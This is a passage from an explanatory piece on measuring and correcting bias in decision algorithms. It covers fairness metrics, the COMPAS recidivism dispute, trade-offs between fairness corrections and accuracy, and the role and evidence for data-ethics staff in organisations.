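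British police forces learned of the group differences in their database searches. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had responded by raising the match threshold, which cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56% to 14%. The chiefs reversed the change after forces complained that they were losing leads.

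## Measuring and correcting bias, and the choices that remain

British police chiefs could reduce wrong matches only by accepting fewer leads. Most corrections involve a similar trade-off, starting with the choice of measure, because a system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another.

### Four measures

Write $\hat Y=1$ when a system selects or flags someone, $Y=1$ when that person has the outcome being predicted, and $A$ for the person's group. The simplest measure is the ratio of two groups' selection rates:

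$$\frac{P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)}{P(\hat Y=1\mid A=b)}$$

where $b$ is the group selected more often. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, trace the rule to American guidelines on employee selection from 1978. The managers in the chess club example, who hired 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, have a ratio of 0.6 and fail.

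An employer can calculate this ratio without knowing who deserved the job, so it does not account for real differences in qualification. The ratio also depends on which outcome the employer or lender counts. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio of approvals is 0.97, but the lender refuses the second group two and a half times as often as the first.

Equal error rates, which researchers call equalized odds, require records of what actually happened. The two rates are

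$$\text{FPR}=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,A),\qquad \text{FNR}=P(\hat Y=0\mid Y=1,A)$$

The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses. Both rates should be the same for every group.

Equal predictive value uses the same records but a different denominator. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome:

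$$\text{PPV}=P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,A)$$

The last measure comes from changing only the protected attribute in each person's record, $x$, and counting how often the decision changes:

$$P\big(\hat Y(x,a)\neq \hat Y(x,b)\big)$$

Résumé tests with swapped names work this way. A developer can run such a test before anyone uses the system, because it needs no data on outcomes. But, as with the programs that GPT-4o wrote, it cannot detect proxies. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) describes counterfactual fairness, a stricter standard by Kusner and colleagues. It requires the same decision in an imagined world where the person had belonged to the other group. A woman who joined a women's chess club probably would not have joined it if she had been a man, so the tester has to decide what else about her would have been different, and can't determine that from records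 alone.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS, the reoffending tool mentioned earlier, which the company Northpointe made. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that reporters used a public records request to get scores for 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, matched them to criminal records and looked for new arrests within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 and above as higher risk. The table covers the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in their two-year data.

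| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion. The company argued that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups, since roughly six in ten people with that rating in each group were arrested again. It said the unequal error rates were a natural result of applying unbiased scoring to groups with different distributions of scores.

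ProPublica and Northpointe agreed on the counts but divided them by different totals, which are easy to confuse. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that 45% of Black defendants rated higher risk were misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones. Those percentages are actually the share of defendants *not arrested again* who had been rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants were not arrested again, so by this measure the error rate was higher for white defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

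ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age, sex and criminal history who had the same later record. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, using methods designed to isolate the effect of race, estimate that Black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of comparable people. These results would be more damaging to Northpointe than unequal error rates, but they depend on adjusting for everything else that affects the score. ProPublica sorted defendants into only three age bands, although age was the strongest predictor. COMPAS also uses defendants' answers to a questionnaire, which are not in the public data.

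However, Black defendants were arrested again more often than white defendants in every risk category. Among those rated low risk, the rates were 35% and 29%. Han and colleagues detected no racial difference within risk categories at first, but one became significant in the low-risk category after about nine months. They suggest that unequal access to housing, work and support may be responsible. Heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could produce the same pattern. The length of a study, such as six months or two years, may therefore affect whether it finds COMPAS equally accurate for both groups.

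*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a flaw in the data as well. ProPublica made an error in building its two-year files, which left them with too many people who were arrested again. This inflates the base rates and the predictive values, but it should affect the error rates much less because they are calculated separately for people who were and were not arrested again.

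### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both sides when base rates differ. The proof is short. Take a group of $n$ people with base rate $p$. The number with the outcome is $np$, and the tool correctly flags $np(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the $n(1-p)$ people without the outcome gives

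$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, each with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
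| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The designers could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17% and keep its PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then miss 74% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 40% of the other group's. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes.

The same formula shows how much of the COMPAS gap was unavoidable. If both groups had the PPV and FNR that ProPublica found for all defendants together (0.61 and 37%), the false positive rates would be about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, which accounts for 16 of the 21 points. The rest arises because, among defendants who were arrested again, COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black defendants than white defendants.

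An unavoidable gap can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which high-risk people get a longer penalty, $t_{\max}$, and everyone else gets $t_{\min}$. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants is

$$(t_{\max}-t_{\min})\times(\text{FPR}_{\text{Black}}-\text{FPR}_{\text{white}})$$

If a higher-risk rating added ten months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two months more on average than white ones.

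The argument also relies on the base rates being accurate, although they count arrests rather than crimes. Suppose that 30% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded rates are 27% and 15%. A model that predicts those two figures looks more accurate than one that predicts 30% for everybody, but is less accurate about who reoffends. For this reason, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that requiring fairness need not reduce any accuracy that matters.

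I think that is right as a possibility, but their evidence cannot establish it for COMPAS.

They acknowledge that reliable data exist only on who is arrested, not on who commits crimes. If real crime rates differ between groups as much as recorded arrest rates do, forcing the groups' predictions to match makes them less accurate, and nobody has the data to tell whether they do differ that much.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that standard models amplify the bias in the COMPAS data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions of a model trained on them. But the labels were COMPAS's own scores, so the result shows that a model imitating COMPAS exaggerates the racial gap in those scores, not that COMPAS amplified bias in the data Northpointe used to build it.

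### Corrections before, during and after training

Reweighting changes the data before training. It makes some examples count for more than others, so that group and label are no longer linked. Each example in group $a$ with label $y$ gets the weight

$$w(a,y)=\frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}$$

In the chess club example, each woman the managers hired counts as 1.33 people and each man they hired as 0.8. Rejected women count as 0.86 and rejected men as 1.2. The weighted hiring rate is then 40% for both sexes. It is also 40% for both chess club members and non-members, so a model trained without data on sex gives every applicant the same score. Reweighting removes the whole gap here because the managers ignored club membership. If they had also penalised members, some of the gap would remain.

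A constraint acts during training. The developer adds a penalty to the error that training minimises:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta)+\lambda\,|\text{gap}(\theta)|$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ is the ordinary error, and the gap can be a difference in selection rates or error rates. The value of $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to close the gap. Another version trains a second model to guess people's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model when the guesses succeed. (Zhao and colleagues applied their constraints to image labels after training.)

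Group thresholds set a separate cutoff for each group without changing the trained model. A court could raise the COMPAS cutoff for Black defendants until their false positive rate fell to that of white defendants. More Black reoffenders would then be rated low risk, and two people with the same score could get different ratings because of their race. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests.

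*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) compared more than 11,000 models and found that adjusting the most accurate one after training could match every one of the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. This is the largest test of the usual view, given in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), that methods used during training typically achieve the best balance, and it contradicts that view at least for equal error rates. An organisation that may lawfully use group membership in its decisions therefore has good reason to try adjustment after training first, since it is the simplest method.

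None of these techniques corrects a poorly chosen prediction target. The hospital algorithm could have predicted spending with equal error rates for Black and white patients and still ranked Black patients below equally ill white patients, so Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label instead.

### What recent comparisons found

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, tested seven corrections on 44 datasets. Varying the protected attribute produced 136 scenarios and 5,440 trained models. No method was consistently the best. Many corrections changed the measures of fairness and accuracy by no more than 0.01, and where fairness did improve, accuracy often fell. Every method's results depended partly on how well the other features predicted the protected attribute, as one would expect if much of the bias comes through proxies.

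In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight such corrections with eight ways of prompting a language model to make the predictions. The table shows some of their results for race in the COMPAS data. The gap is the difference between racial groups in how often people who were not arrested again were wrongly labelled likely reoffenders, the same kind of gap that ProPublica reported.

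| Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional models, no correction | 64.6% | 23.6 points |
| Before training: weakening correlations with race | 64.3% | 5.8 points |
| During training: second model guesses race | 65.3% | 11.3 points |
| After training: equalising error rates | 60.5% | 2.2 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 64.3% | 77.8 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, examples chosen for fairness | 60.4% | 18.5 points |

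Removing three-quarters of the gap barely reduced accuracy, while removing nearly all of it reduced accuracy by four points. The language model was about as accurate as the uncorrected models, but its gap was more than three times as large, and someone who checked only accuracy would have missed this. Li and colleagues also explain why earlier studies found smaller gaps in language models. Those studies used test sets with equal numbers from each group and with each outcome, and the measured gaps grew by 36% to 138% on realistic data.

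A correction can also reduce bias on one measure and increase it on another. When the researchers used the second-model method to predict who earns more than $50,000, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners fell from 18.1 to 4.8 percentage points. But the gap between how often the models correctly identified male and female high earners rose from 9.6 to 21.8 points.

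An average can also hide which group loses when another gains. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, applied eight corrections to each of 32 prediction tasks. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 164 of the 256 combinations, and the advantaged group's fell in 133. The researchers then applied the best correction only to the disadvantaged group, which kept the gains without the losses and raised the overall selection rate by about one point. A lender could accept that increase, but a medical school with 150 places could not, because every additional offer to one group would mean one fewer to another.

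Results for image models are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) found that most specialised corrections did not reliably beat an ordinary model with carefully chosen training settings. Training on altered copies of the images did better, and often improved both fairness and accuracy. Ordinary good practice, such as balancing the data and filling in missing values, is not dependable either. *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2025), a small study of 45 training runs, found that such steps improved fairness on a credit dataset but not on an income one.

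These comparisons show that corrections can work, sometimes with few drawbacks, but a developer cannot choose one based on how it performed elsewhere. Developers have to test each one on the organisation's own data, using more than one measure.

### Compared with human decision-makers

Some researchers object that all this holds algorithms to a standard that people would fail. The best-known evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail in New York City. They trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released. In one simulation, following the model instead of the judges cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. They found that the model could achieve these gains while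 also reducing racial disparities.

Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, which is the selective labels problem again. The researchers therefore compared judges who differ in leniency but see broadly similar defendants, because cases are assigned largely by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. The model picks the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and the researchers compare the known outcomes of the remaining 70 with those of the 70 the strict judge released. The method can test only decisions to jail more people than a lenient judge would, because there are no outcomes for people whom even lenient judges jail.

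*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, the source of the college admissions simulation, adds that an algorithm's bias can be easier to find and repair than a person's. An investigator can check what the algorithm was built to predict and rerun it with one input changed, but can't do the same with a judge, who may not know why he refused bail. The hospital algorithm supports this argument, since its manufacturer removed most of the measured bias by changing a label, and no comparable change exists for thousands of doctors.

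But the advantage depends on access. Northpointe kept its formula secret, and ProPublica could test COMPAS only because Florida has strong public records laws. The Dutch parents and Derek Mobley had no such access. An algorithm that outsiders cannot examine may be harder to challenge than an official who has to give reasons.

A fair comparison also has to involve the particular algorithm and the people it would replace. The New York result is weak evidence about COMPAS, which, according to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, is right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as people with no expertise in criminal justice. Since judges may ignore a tool's advice or follow it selectively, the comparison should be between judges who use the tool and judges who don't. Both groups should face similar cases and be evaluated on the same outcome.

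Even a careful comparison of a model with judges fails if the outcome used to compare them is biased. If police arrest one group more readily, a model trained on arrests can predict arrests better than judges do and still be less fair. The comparison can also mislead if judges pursue aims that are not built into the model, such as keeping a parent with young children.

### Decisions that no formula makes

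Someone has to decide which groups to compare. The COMPAS dispute was about race, but the tool also treated the sexes unequally by Northpointe's preferred measure. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women, so the rating overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Checking every combination of sex, race and age soon leaves too few people in each group to measure bias reliably. Correcting bias on one attribute can also make it worse on another, as happened in earlier work cited by Chen and colleagues.

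The choice of measure should depend on what happens to the people flagged. If they go to jail, a false positive does the most direct harm, and unequal false positive rates mean that innocent members of one group bear more of that harm. If they receive extra medical care, the people harmed are the ones the system misses. An employer with a fixed number of interviews to offer may care most about selection rates. These are judgments about harm, so people can disagree about them even when they agree on all the figures.

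The same is true of cost. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a reoffender is between 2.6 and 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone else. If it is $c$ times as bad, the cheapest policy is to flag everyone whose chance of reoffending exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+c}$$

The cutoff is 28% when $c$ is 2.6, and 6% when $c$ is 15. With a cutoff of 6%, a court would treat someone with a 94% chance of staying out of trouble as high risk, and data cannot show whether that is acceptable.

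The first decision is whether to build the system at all, and developers often skip it. In ProPublica's two-year data, COMPAS predicted correctly for about 65% of defendants, while predicting that nobody would be arrested again would have been correct for about 55%. A court has to decide whether a gain of ten percentage points justifies the errors and their unequal distribution, or whether the money would do more good elsewhere. If its main concern is missed hearings, for example, it could send every defendant a reminder, which requires no prediction.

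## What data-ethics staff do, and the argument for employing them

Whoever is building a system often ends up choosing its targets, measures and cutoffs. Some organisations employ a specialist to make sure somebody considers these choices deliberately. The British government has published detailed descriptions of this job.

### The job on paper

A team at the Government Digital Service (GDS), which works on digital standards across British government, drew up the role of "data ethicist" in 2021. The team first surveyed 50 people working in data and AI ethics and held a workshop with 25, according to GDS's *What skills do you need for working in data ethics?* (2021). The ethicist would give expert advice, help colleagues apply good practice, and give people a space to raise concerns.

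*Data Ethicist*, the full description from Data in government, lists ten skills. Most involve people and argument, such as applying social science, mediating between departments and understanding the discrimination that different groups face. The ethicist also needs enough technical knowledge "to hold meaningful conversations with data science experts" about problems such as bias in data. The list does not include running a statistical test for bias, so an ethicist with only these skills would need a data scientist's help to run one.

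The government last revised the role description on 28 August 2026. This version, Government Digital and Data's *Data and artificial intelligence ethicist*, adds AI to the title and two junior levels below the existing lead and head. A lead should be able to challenge the assumptions in a data science project, but the description doesn't give anyone the power to stop a project.

Individual posts vary. In early 2026 the Ministry of Justice's *Data Ethics Lead* advert offered £58,511 to £69,150 outside London for someone to sign off projects at key stages, check that teams had sorted them by risk, run workshops and manage three ethicists. The ministry required experience of governance or risk work, but not of statistics or programming. GDS's *Data and AI Ethicist* (2025) advertised three posts to develop standards for the whole of government, including a standard under which public bodies publish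 details of the algorithms they use. Someone in one of those three posts might never examine a particular model.

Other definitions are broader. In SFIA, an international framework of digital skills, *Artificial intelligence (AI) and data ethics* covers ethical practice in the design, development, deployment and use of these technologies. In the United States, *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026) analysed 1,143 advertisements for privacy jobs and found that employers often add AI governance to existing privacy posts. That may make someone whose main expertise is privacy responsible for bias, even though a company can handle personal data lawfully and still train its model on a biased label.

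### How many organisations have such staff

Estimates of the share of organisations with data-ethics staff run from 6% to 46%, partly because surveys ask different questions. In July 2024 McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries for *The state of AI*. Of these respondents, 6% said their organisations had hired AI ethics specialists, and 13% said theirs had hired AI compliance specialists. These figures exclude existing employees who took on the work.

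The highest figure comes from *How organizations are preparing their workforce for AI adoption*, by Gallagher, an insurance broker that also advises employers. In it, 46% of respondents had hired an AI ethics officer or given the title to an existing employee, which could include a manager who does the work for an hour a week. The same share said they had a chief AI officer. That is surprisingly high, given that only 22 of the 351 organisations surveyed in *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (2026) placed their most senior AI governance role at top executive level.

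In that survey, 27.5% of organisations in Europe and 40.8% in North America had "responsible AI leads". These shares are probably too high for organisations in general, because the researchers looked for ones that visibly used AI or were already active in governing it. An organisation may also have the role without giving it much power. Of the 285 organisations that answered a question about authority, 58 said their most senior AI governance role could approve or veto systems.

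Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a survey, run with McKinsey, on who had primary responsibility for AI governance. Dedicated AI governance roles had primary responsibility at 17% of organisations in 2025, up from 14% in 2024. The report's highlights describe this as 17% growth in such roles, but 17% is the share of organisations. Information security was responsible at 21%, risk and compliance at 19%, and internal audit or ethics at only 5%. The survey does not count people whose job is specifically to find bias, who are presumably rarer.

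### One hiring model, step by step

To see what a specialist could add, suppose a company wants a model to choose which applicants for call-centre jobs to interview. The developers plan to predict the rating that managers give new employees after a year.

The ethicist first questions that target by asking the developers to compare the ratings with another record of performance, the share of calls each employee resolves. Among employees rated 3 out of 5, women resolve 78% of their calls and men 71%, so managers have probably been underrating women. A similar comparison exposed the problem with the hospital algorithm. The team decides to predict resolved calls instead, though this record may have its own bias, since some customers hang up on people with foreign accents. The step produces a short statement of what the model predicts, what that stands in for, which alternatives the team rejected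 and what could still be wrong.

Next she documents where the data came from. The company has 12,000 past applications, but it knows how people performed only for the 1,500 it hired. Only 45 of those employees were 50 or older. The data record lists the source and date of each field, the number of people in each group and the gaps, so readers can see that the model has little evidence about older workers.

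The developers then test the model on 2,000 recent applicants. Their ages and disabilities come from a voluntary form that the model never receives.

| Group | Applicants | Chosen for interview | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 1,600 | 512 | 32% |
| 50 and over | 400 | 88 | 22% |
| Disabled, any age | 60 | 15 | 25% |

The ratio for older applicants is 22/32, or 0.69, which fails the four-fifths rule. The developers trace most of the gap to one feature, the number of years since an applicant's last qualification. When they remove this feature and retrain, the model chooses 28% of older applicants and 30.5% of younger ones, a ratio of 0.92. The result for disabled applicants is much less certain because there are only 60 of them, and their underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 36%. The test report should therefore call the result unknown, because "no significant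 difference" would sound reassuring.

To choose a measure, the ethicist meets recruiters, call-centre staff and groups that represent older and disabled jobseekers. Several of them want good workers of every age to have the same chance of an interview. The company cannot check this because its records cover only the people it hired, so the group settles on a selection ratio of at least 0.8. The company also agrees to interview a random 1 in 20 of the applicants whom the model rejects, or 70 of the 1,400 in a batch this size, and to hire those who do well. A disability group points out a problem that no test of the model would have found: the online form has a time limit, which stops some people from applying at all. The ethicist records the measure, the reasons for it and any objections.

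The ethicist then sets conditions for release. She could draw on Stanford HAI's examples of good practice, in which a team fixes its failure thresholds before launch, and an employer has a person review every rejection, tells applicants about the tool and lets them ask for reconsideration. Because reviewers tend to follow biased advice, she also asks them to tally their decisions by group. She lists the conditions in a document and names a manager who can switch the model off.

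After release, the developers repeat the test every three months and log the results. Suppose the ratio for older applicants falls to 0.74 after the company starts recruiting for a new kind of job. Because everyone agreed on 0.8 in advance, the manager doesn't have to argue about whether 0.74 is bad enough and switches the model off until the developers find the cause.

Data scientists do most of the calculations in this example. The ethicist requests comparisons that the team had not planned and records the answers where others can check them. An ethicist who works 220 days a year and has 40 projects can spend only five and a half days on each, which is one reason to sort projects by risk and concentrate on the most serious.

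### The argument for the job

The case for employing such people rests on four premises:

1. Bias enters systems largely through choices that people make.
2. Ordinary engineering training does not prepare people to notice those choices.
3. Someone trained and assigned to look for bias will find more of it.
4. The organisation will change its product in response.

There is good evidence that design choices affect a model's results. Changing only the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients whom a model selected from the same hospital data. In one set of photographs, moving a cutoff removed most of the measured amplification of bias.

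The evidence about engineers' training is weaker. In the survey used by Stanford HAI, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI, up from 51% a year earlier. But responsible AI includes security and privacy as well as bias, and respondents were judging their own organisations. *Understanding the Skills Gap between Higher Education and Industry in the UK* (2024) found relatively little demand for ethics skills among employers recruiting for AI jobs, though what employers ask for may differ from what engineers can do. The study also notes that universities are increasingly teaching ethics in computing courses, so a lack of ethics training may become less common among engineers.

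Some of the cases already described weaken the argument for employing data-ethics staff, because the people who saw the problem did not have the title of ethicist. Amazon's own team saw it in one case and a junior administrator at St George's in another, and *Gender Shades* was the work of computer scientists.

If specialists do find more bias, the reason could be their training or simply that they were assigned to look for it. Comparing results across groups reveals problems that an average accuracy figure hides. But if the benefit comes from having the time, the data and an instruction to look, an ordinary data scientist could do equally well. To test this, people with and without the training would have to examine the same system for the same length of time. GDS wrote in 2021 that the role had been "extremely successful" in the private sector, but gave no evidence.

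Organisations sometimes act on evidence of bias. The hospital algorithm's manufacturer developed a better label. At St George's, the administrator's manager told him to keep quiet. British police chiefs raised their face-matching threshold and then lowered it again. Whether an organisation changes a product in response to findings depends partly on the authority of the person who reports them.

A company that ignores most warnings about flaws in its systems would gain more by acting on them than by hiring a specialist to find more flaws. If the systems contain $N$ flaws, staff find a share $d$ of them, and the company fixes a share $c$ of those found, then it fixes $Ndc$ flaws. Suppose there are 100 flaws, ordinary staff find 30% of them, and the company fixes a tenth of those, which is 3. Hiring a specialist who doubles the share found to 60% would raise the number fixed to 6. Fixing half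 of the flaws that ordinary staff already find would raise it to 15 without a specialist.

### Who should be responsible

The London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which supports the capital's local councils, recommends that organisations train all their data staff before hiring a dedicated ethicist. In *Hire a dedicated data ethicist*, LOTI argues that hiring one risks leaving ethics to a single person when it should concern everyone who uses or manages data, and that too few people have the full range of skills to meet councils' needs. LOTI also employs an ethicist whom councils can call on, and it filled the post by training one of its own researchers.

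The worry about handing over responsibility depends on how other staff react. Suppose that ordinary staff notice 30% of flaws and a specialist, working independently, catches 40%. Together they find

$$1-(0.7\times0.6)=58\%$$

If other staff stop looking for problems because they see ethics as the specialist's job, the total caught falls to 40%. That is still better than having no specialist, but a specialist who caught only 25% alone would leave the organisation worse off.

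Training everyone avoids this risk and gives knowledge to the people who make the choices. The Local Government Association's *Ethical data stewardship at Gloucestershire County Council* describes regular sessions at team away days and workshops. The council also asked people with relevant experience about its data. They said the data concentrated on negative experiences, and teams rebalanced their datasets. The account is encouraging, but it does not measure whether any decision became fairer. General training also doesn't give anyone the days needed to run a test like the one in the hiring example. LOTI's *Data & AI Ethics Capabilities Framework* partly addresses this by suggesting, among other measures, that councils write data ethics into job descriptions. Self-assessment can also help, and the government released a tool for it with its new ethics framework in December 2025 (Data in government,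 *Building trust in data and AI*, 2025).

A central team can apply the same standards to every project and use what it learns on one to check the next. In August 2026 the Ministry of Justice was recruiting a head for its data ethics and literacy hub, which had two leads and five other staff and expected to grow. The head would make the ministry's ethics framework mandatory. Boston Consulting Group screens projects for risk before they start, and a council of senior executives reviews the high-risk ones. But because a central team works apart from other departments, it may know little about how a particular department collected its data, and product teams may consult it only after they have chosen a target.

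Staff placed in product teams are there when colleagues make those choices. At the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, executives appoint "data stewards" in each part of the business, and the company trains them to help colleagues assess AI projects. But people in such posts may have to criticise their own managers' work. LOTI advises that an ethicist with the power to halt projects should not report to the managers developing them. ITPro's *What is a data ethicist?* argues that an ethicist should not also work as a data scientist, because the two jobs could conflict. That rule would protect independence but exclude some of the people best able to run the tests.

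Outside auditors do not depend on a product manager for promotion, and they can bring statistical skills that a small organisation lacks. But they usually arrive after the developers have made the main choices, and may see only what the client shows them. The audit Workday commissioned, for example, covered only its own applicants. An auditor who received only the call-centre model's selections could have found the gap between age groups, but not the managers' underrating of women. Researchers and journalists who choose their own questions, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, are more independent still, but they need access to the data.

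Organisations can combine these arrangements. The Ministry of Justice has a network of "champions" as well as its hub, and TELUS has a central data office as well as its stewards. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), which describes the arrangements at TELUS and Boston Consulting Group, concludes that there is no clear best practice for organising this work. Its publishers have an interest in the field's growth, because the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, certifies AI governance staff and Credo AI sells governance software. A council that buys a few systems a year could reasonably train its staff and borrow an ethicist for the risky ones, while a company that builds dozens of hiring models has enough work for a central team.

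## Whether trained staff make systems less biased

Nobody appears to have compared systems built by teams with a data-ethics specialist to systems built by teams without one. The closest experiment varied what engineers knew and which data they had, then measured the bias in the programs they wrote.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each write a program that predicts people's maths test scores from the biographical details in a job application. Most were taking a university bootcamp and did the task as graded homework, and about 60 were freelancers. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people, and the researchers compared the resulting 8.2 million predictions with real scores from an international survey of adult skills. They also changed the sex, and nothing else, on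 some records to see whether a program would rate an otherwise identical man and woman differently.

The researchers assigned the engineers to four groups at random.

| Training data | Help with bias |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative | None |
| Representative | None |
| Unrepresentative | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Unrepresentative | The same reminder, plus a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples |

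Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered the plan in advance and described the unrepresentative data as a convenient sample of people who fit the stereotype about who is good at maths. They also varied the rewards within each group, for example by offering some students more extra credit for the same improvement in accuracy.

Biased predictions came mostly from biased data, and engineers with representative data produced fewer of them. About a third of that benefit was indirect. Engineers with better data spent more hours on their programs and responded more strongly to the rewards, probably because an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. A specialist who obtained better data for a team might therefore also get more work out of the engineers. Cowgill and colleagues' conference summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear how a reminder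 compares with the cost of collecting a better sample.

The reminder made programs more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance and not bias. The difference matters for anyone who hopes that awareness will make systems fairer. If several engineers write programs for the same task, the average squared error of their predictions for a group splits into two parts:

$$\text{average squared error}=(\text{average error})^2+\text{variance of the errors}$$

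Suppose four engineers' programs estimate women's scores with errors of −30, −20, 0 and +10 points. The average error is −10 and the average squared error is 350. After a reminder, the engineers take more care and the errors become −15, −10, −10 and −5. The average squared error has fallen by two-thirds, to 112.5, but the programs still underrate women by 10 points on average. A manager who looked only at accuracy would think the reminder had solved the problem.

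Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those who received it did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. The engineers who understood the paper may have been better engineers to begin with, since the researchers could randomly assign who received it but not who understood it. Even so, this result favours employing specialists more than any other, because it suggests that the knowledge is useful but that giving everybody a document is a poor way to convey it.

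Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores for implicit bias wrote less biased programs. The result for minorities is weak where it would matter most, because only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people across four groups, were Black or Latino.

A mixed team still had an advantage. Two men's programs tended to make similar mistakes, so averaging their predictions left much of the error in place. If two programs have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

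$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

Averaging two programs' predictions cuts the variance of their errors by half if the errors are uncorrelated, but only by a quarter if the correlation is 0.5. Averaging a man's program with a woman's was closer to the uncorrelated case. But averaging can't remove a mistake that both programs share, such as one learned from the same unrepresentative data.

None of the four groups had a dedicated specialist, so the experiment tested only parts of the job. The engineers also had no chance to question what they were predicting, which was performance on a maths test with right answers. The hospital algorithm went wrong because its designers chose to predict spending. Catching that kind of mistake might be an ethicist's most valuable contribution, but the experiment did not test it. The engineers also could not look for better data, which was the most effective remedy.

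### Codes, courses and good intentions

Most other experiments measure only what people say they would do. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios and asked how they would act. The researchers told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The decisions of those participants did not differ detectably from those of the others.

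An appeal to personal responsibility did better. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*, randomly assigned 263 American programmers to read one of two texts. One presented technology as something people steer, which makes programmers responsible for its effects. The other presented it as a force people cannot influence. Programmers who read the first expressed a stronger intention to correct bias against marginalised groups. The effect came from those who were relatively comfortable with inequality between groups, since the more egalitarian programmers expressed a strong intention whichever text they read.

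This suggests that a course can influence the people who start out least interested, which is useful for anyone designing one. It is much weaker evidence that a course makes products less biased, because telling a researcher that you would correct a bias is easy, while correcting one at work takes time and may delay a launch. A well-meaning programmer may also choose the wrong correction.

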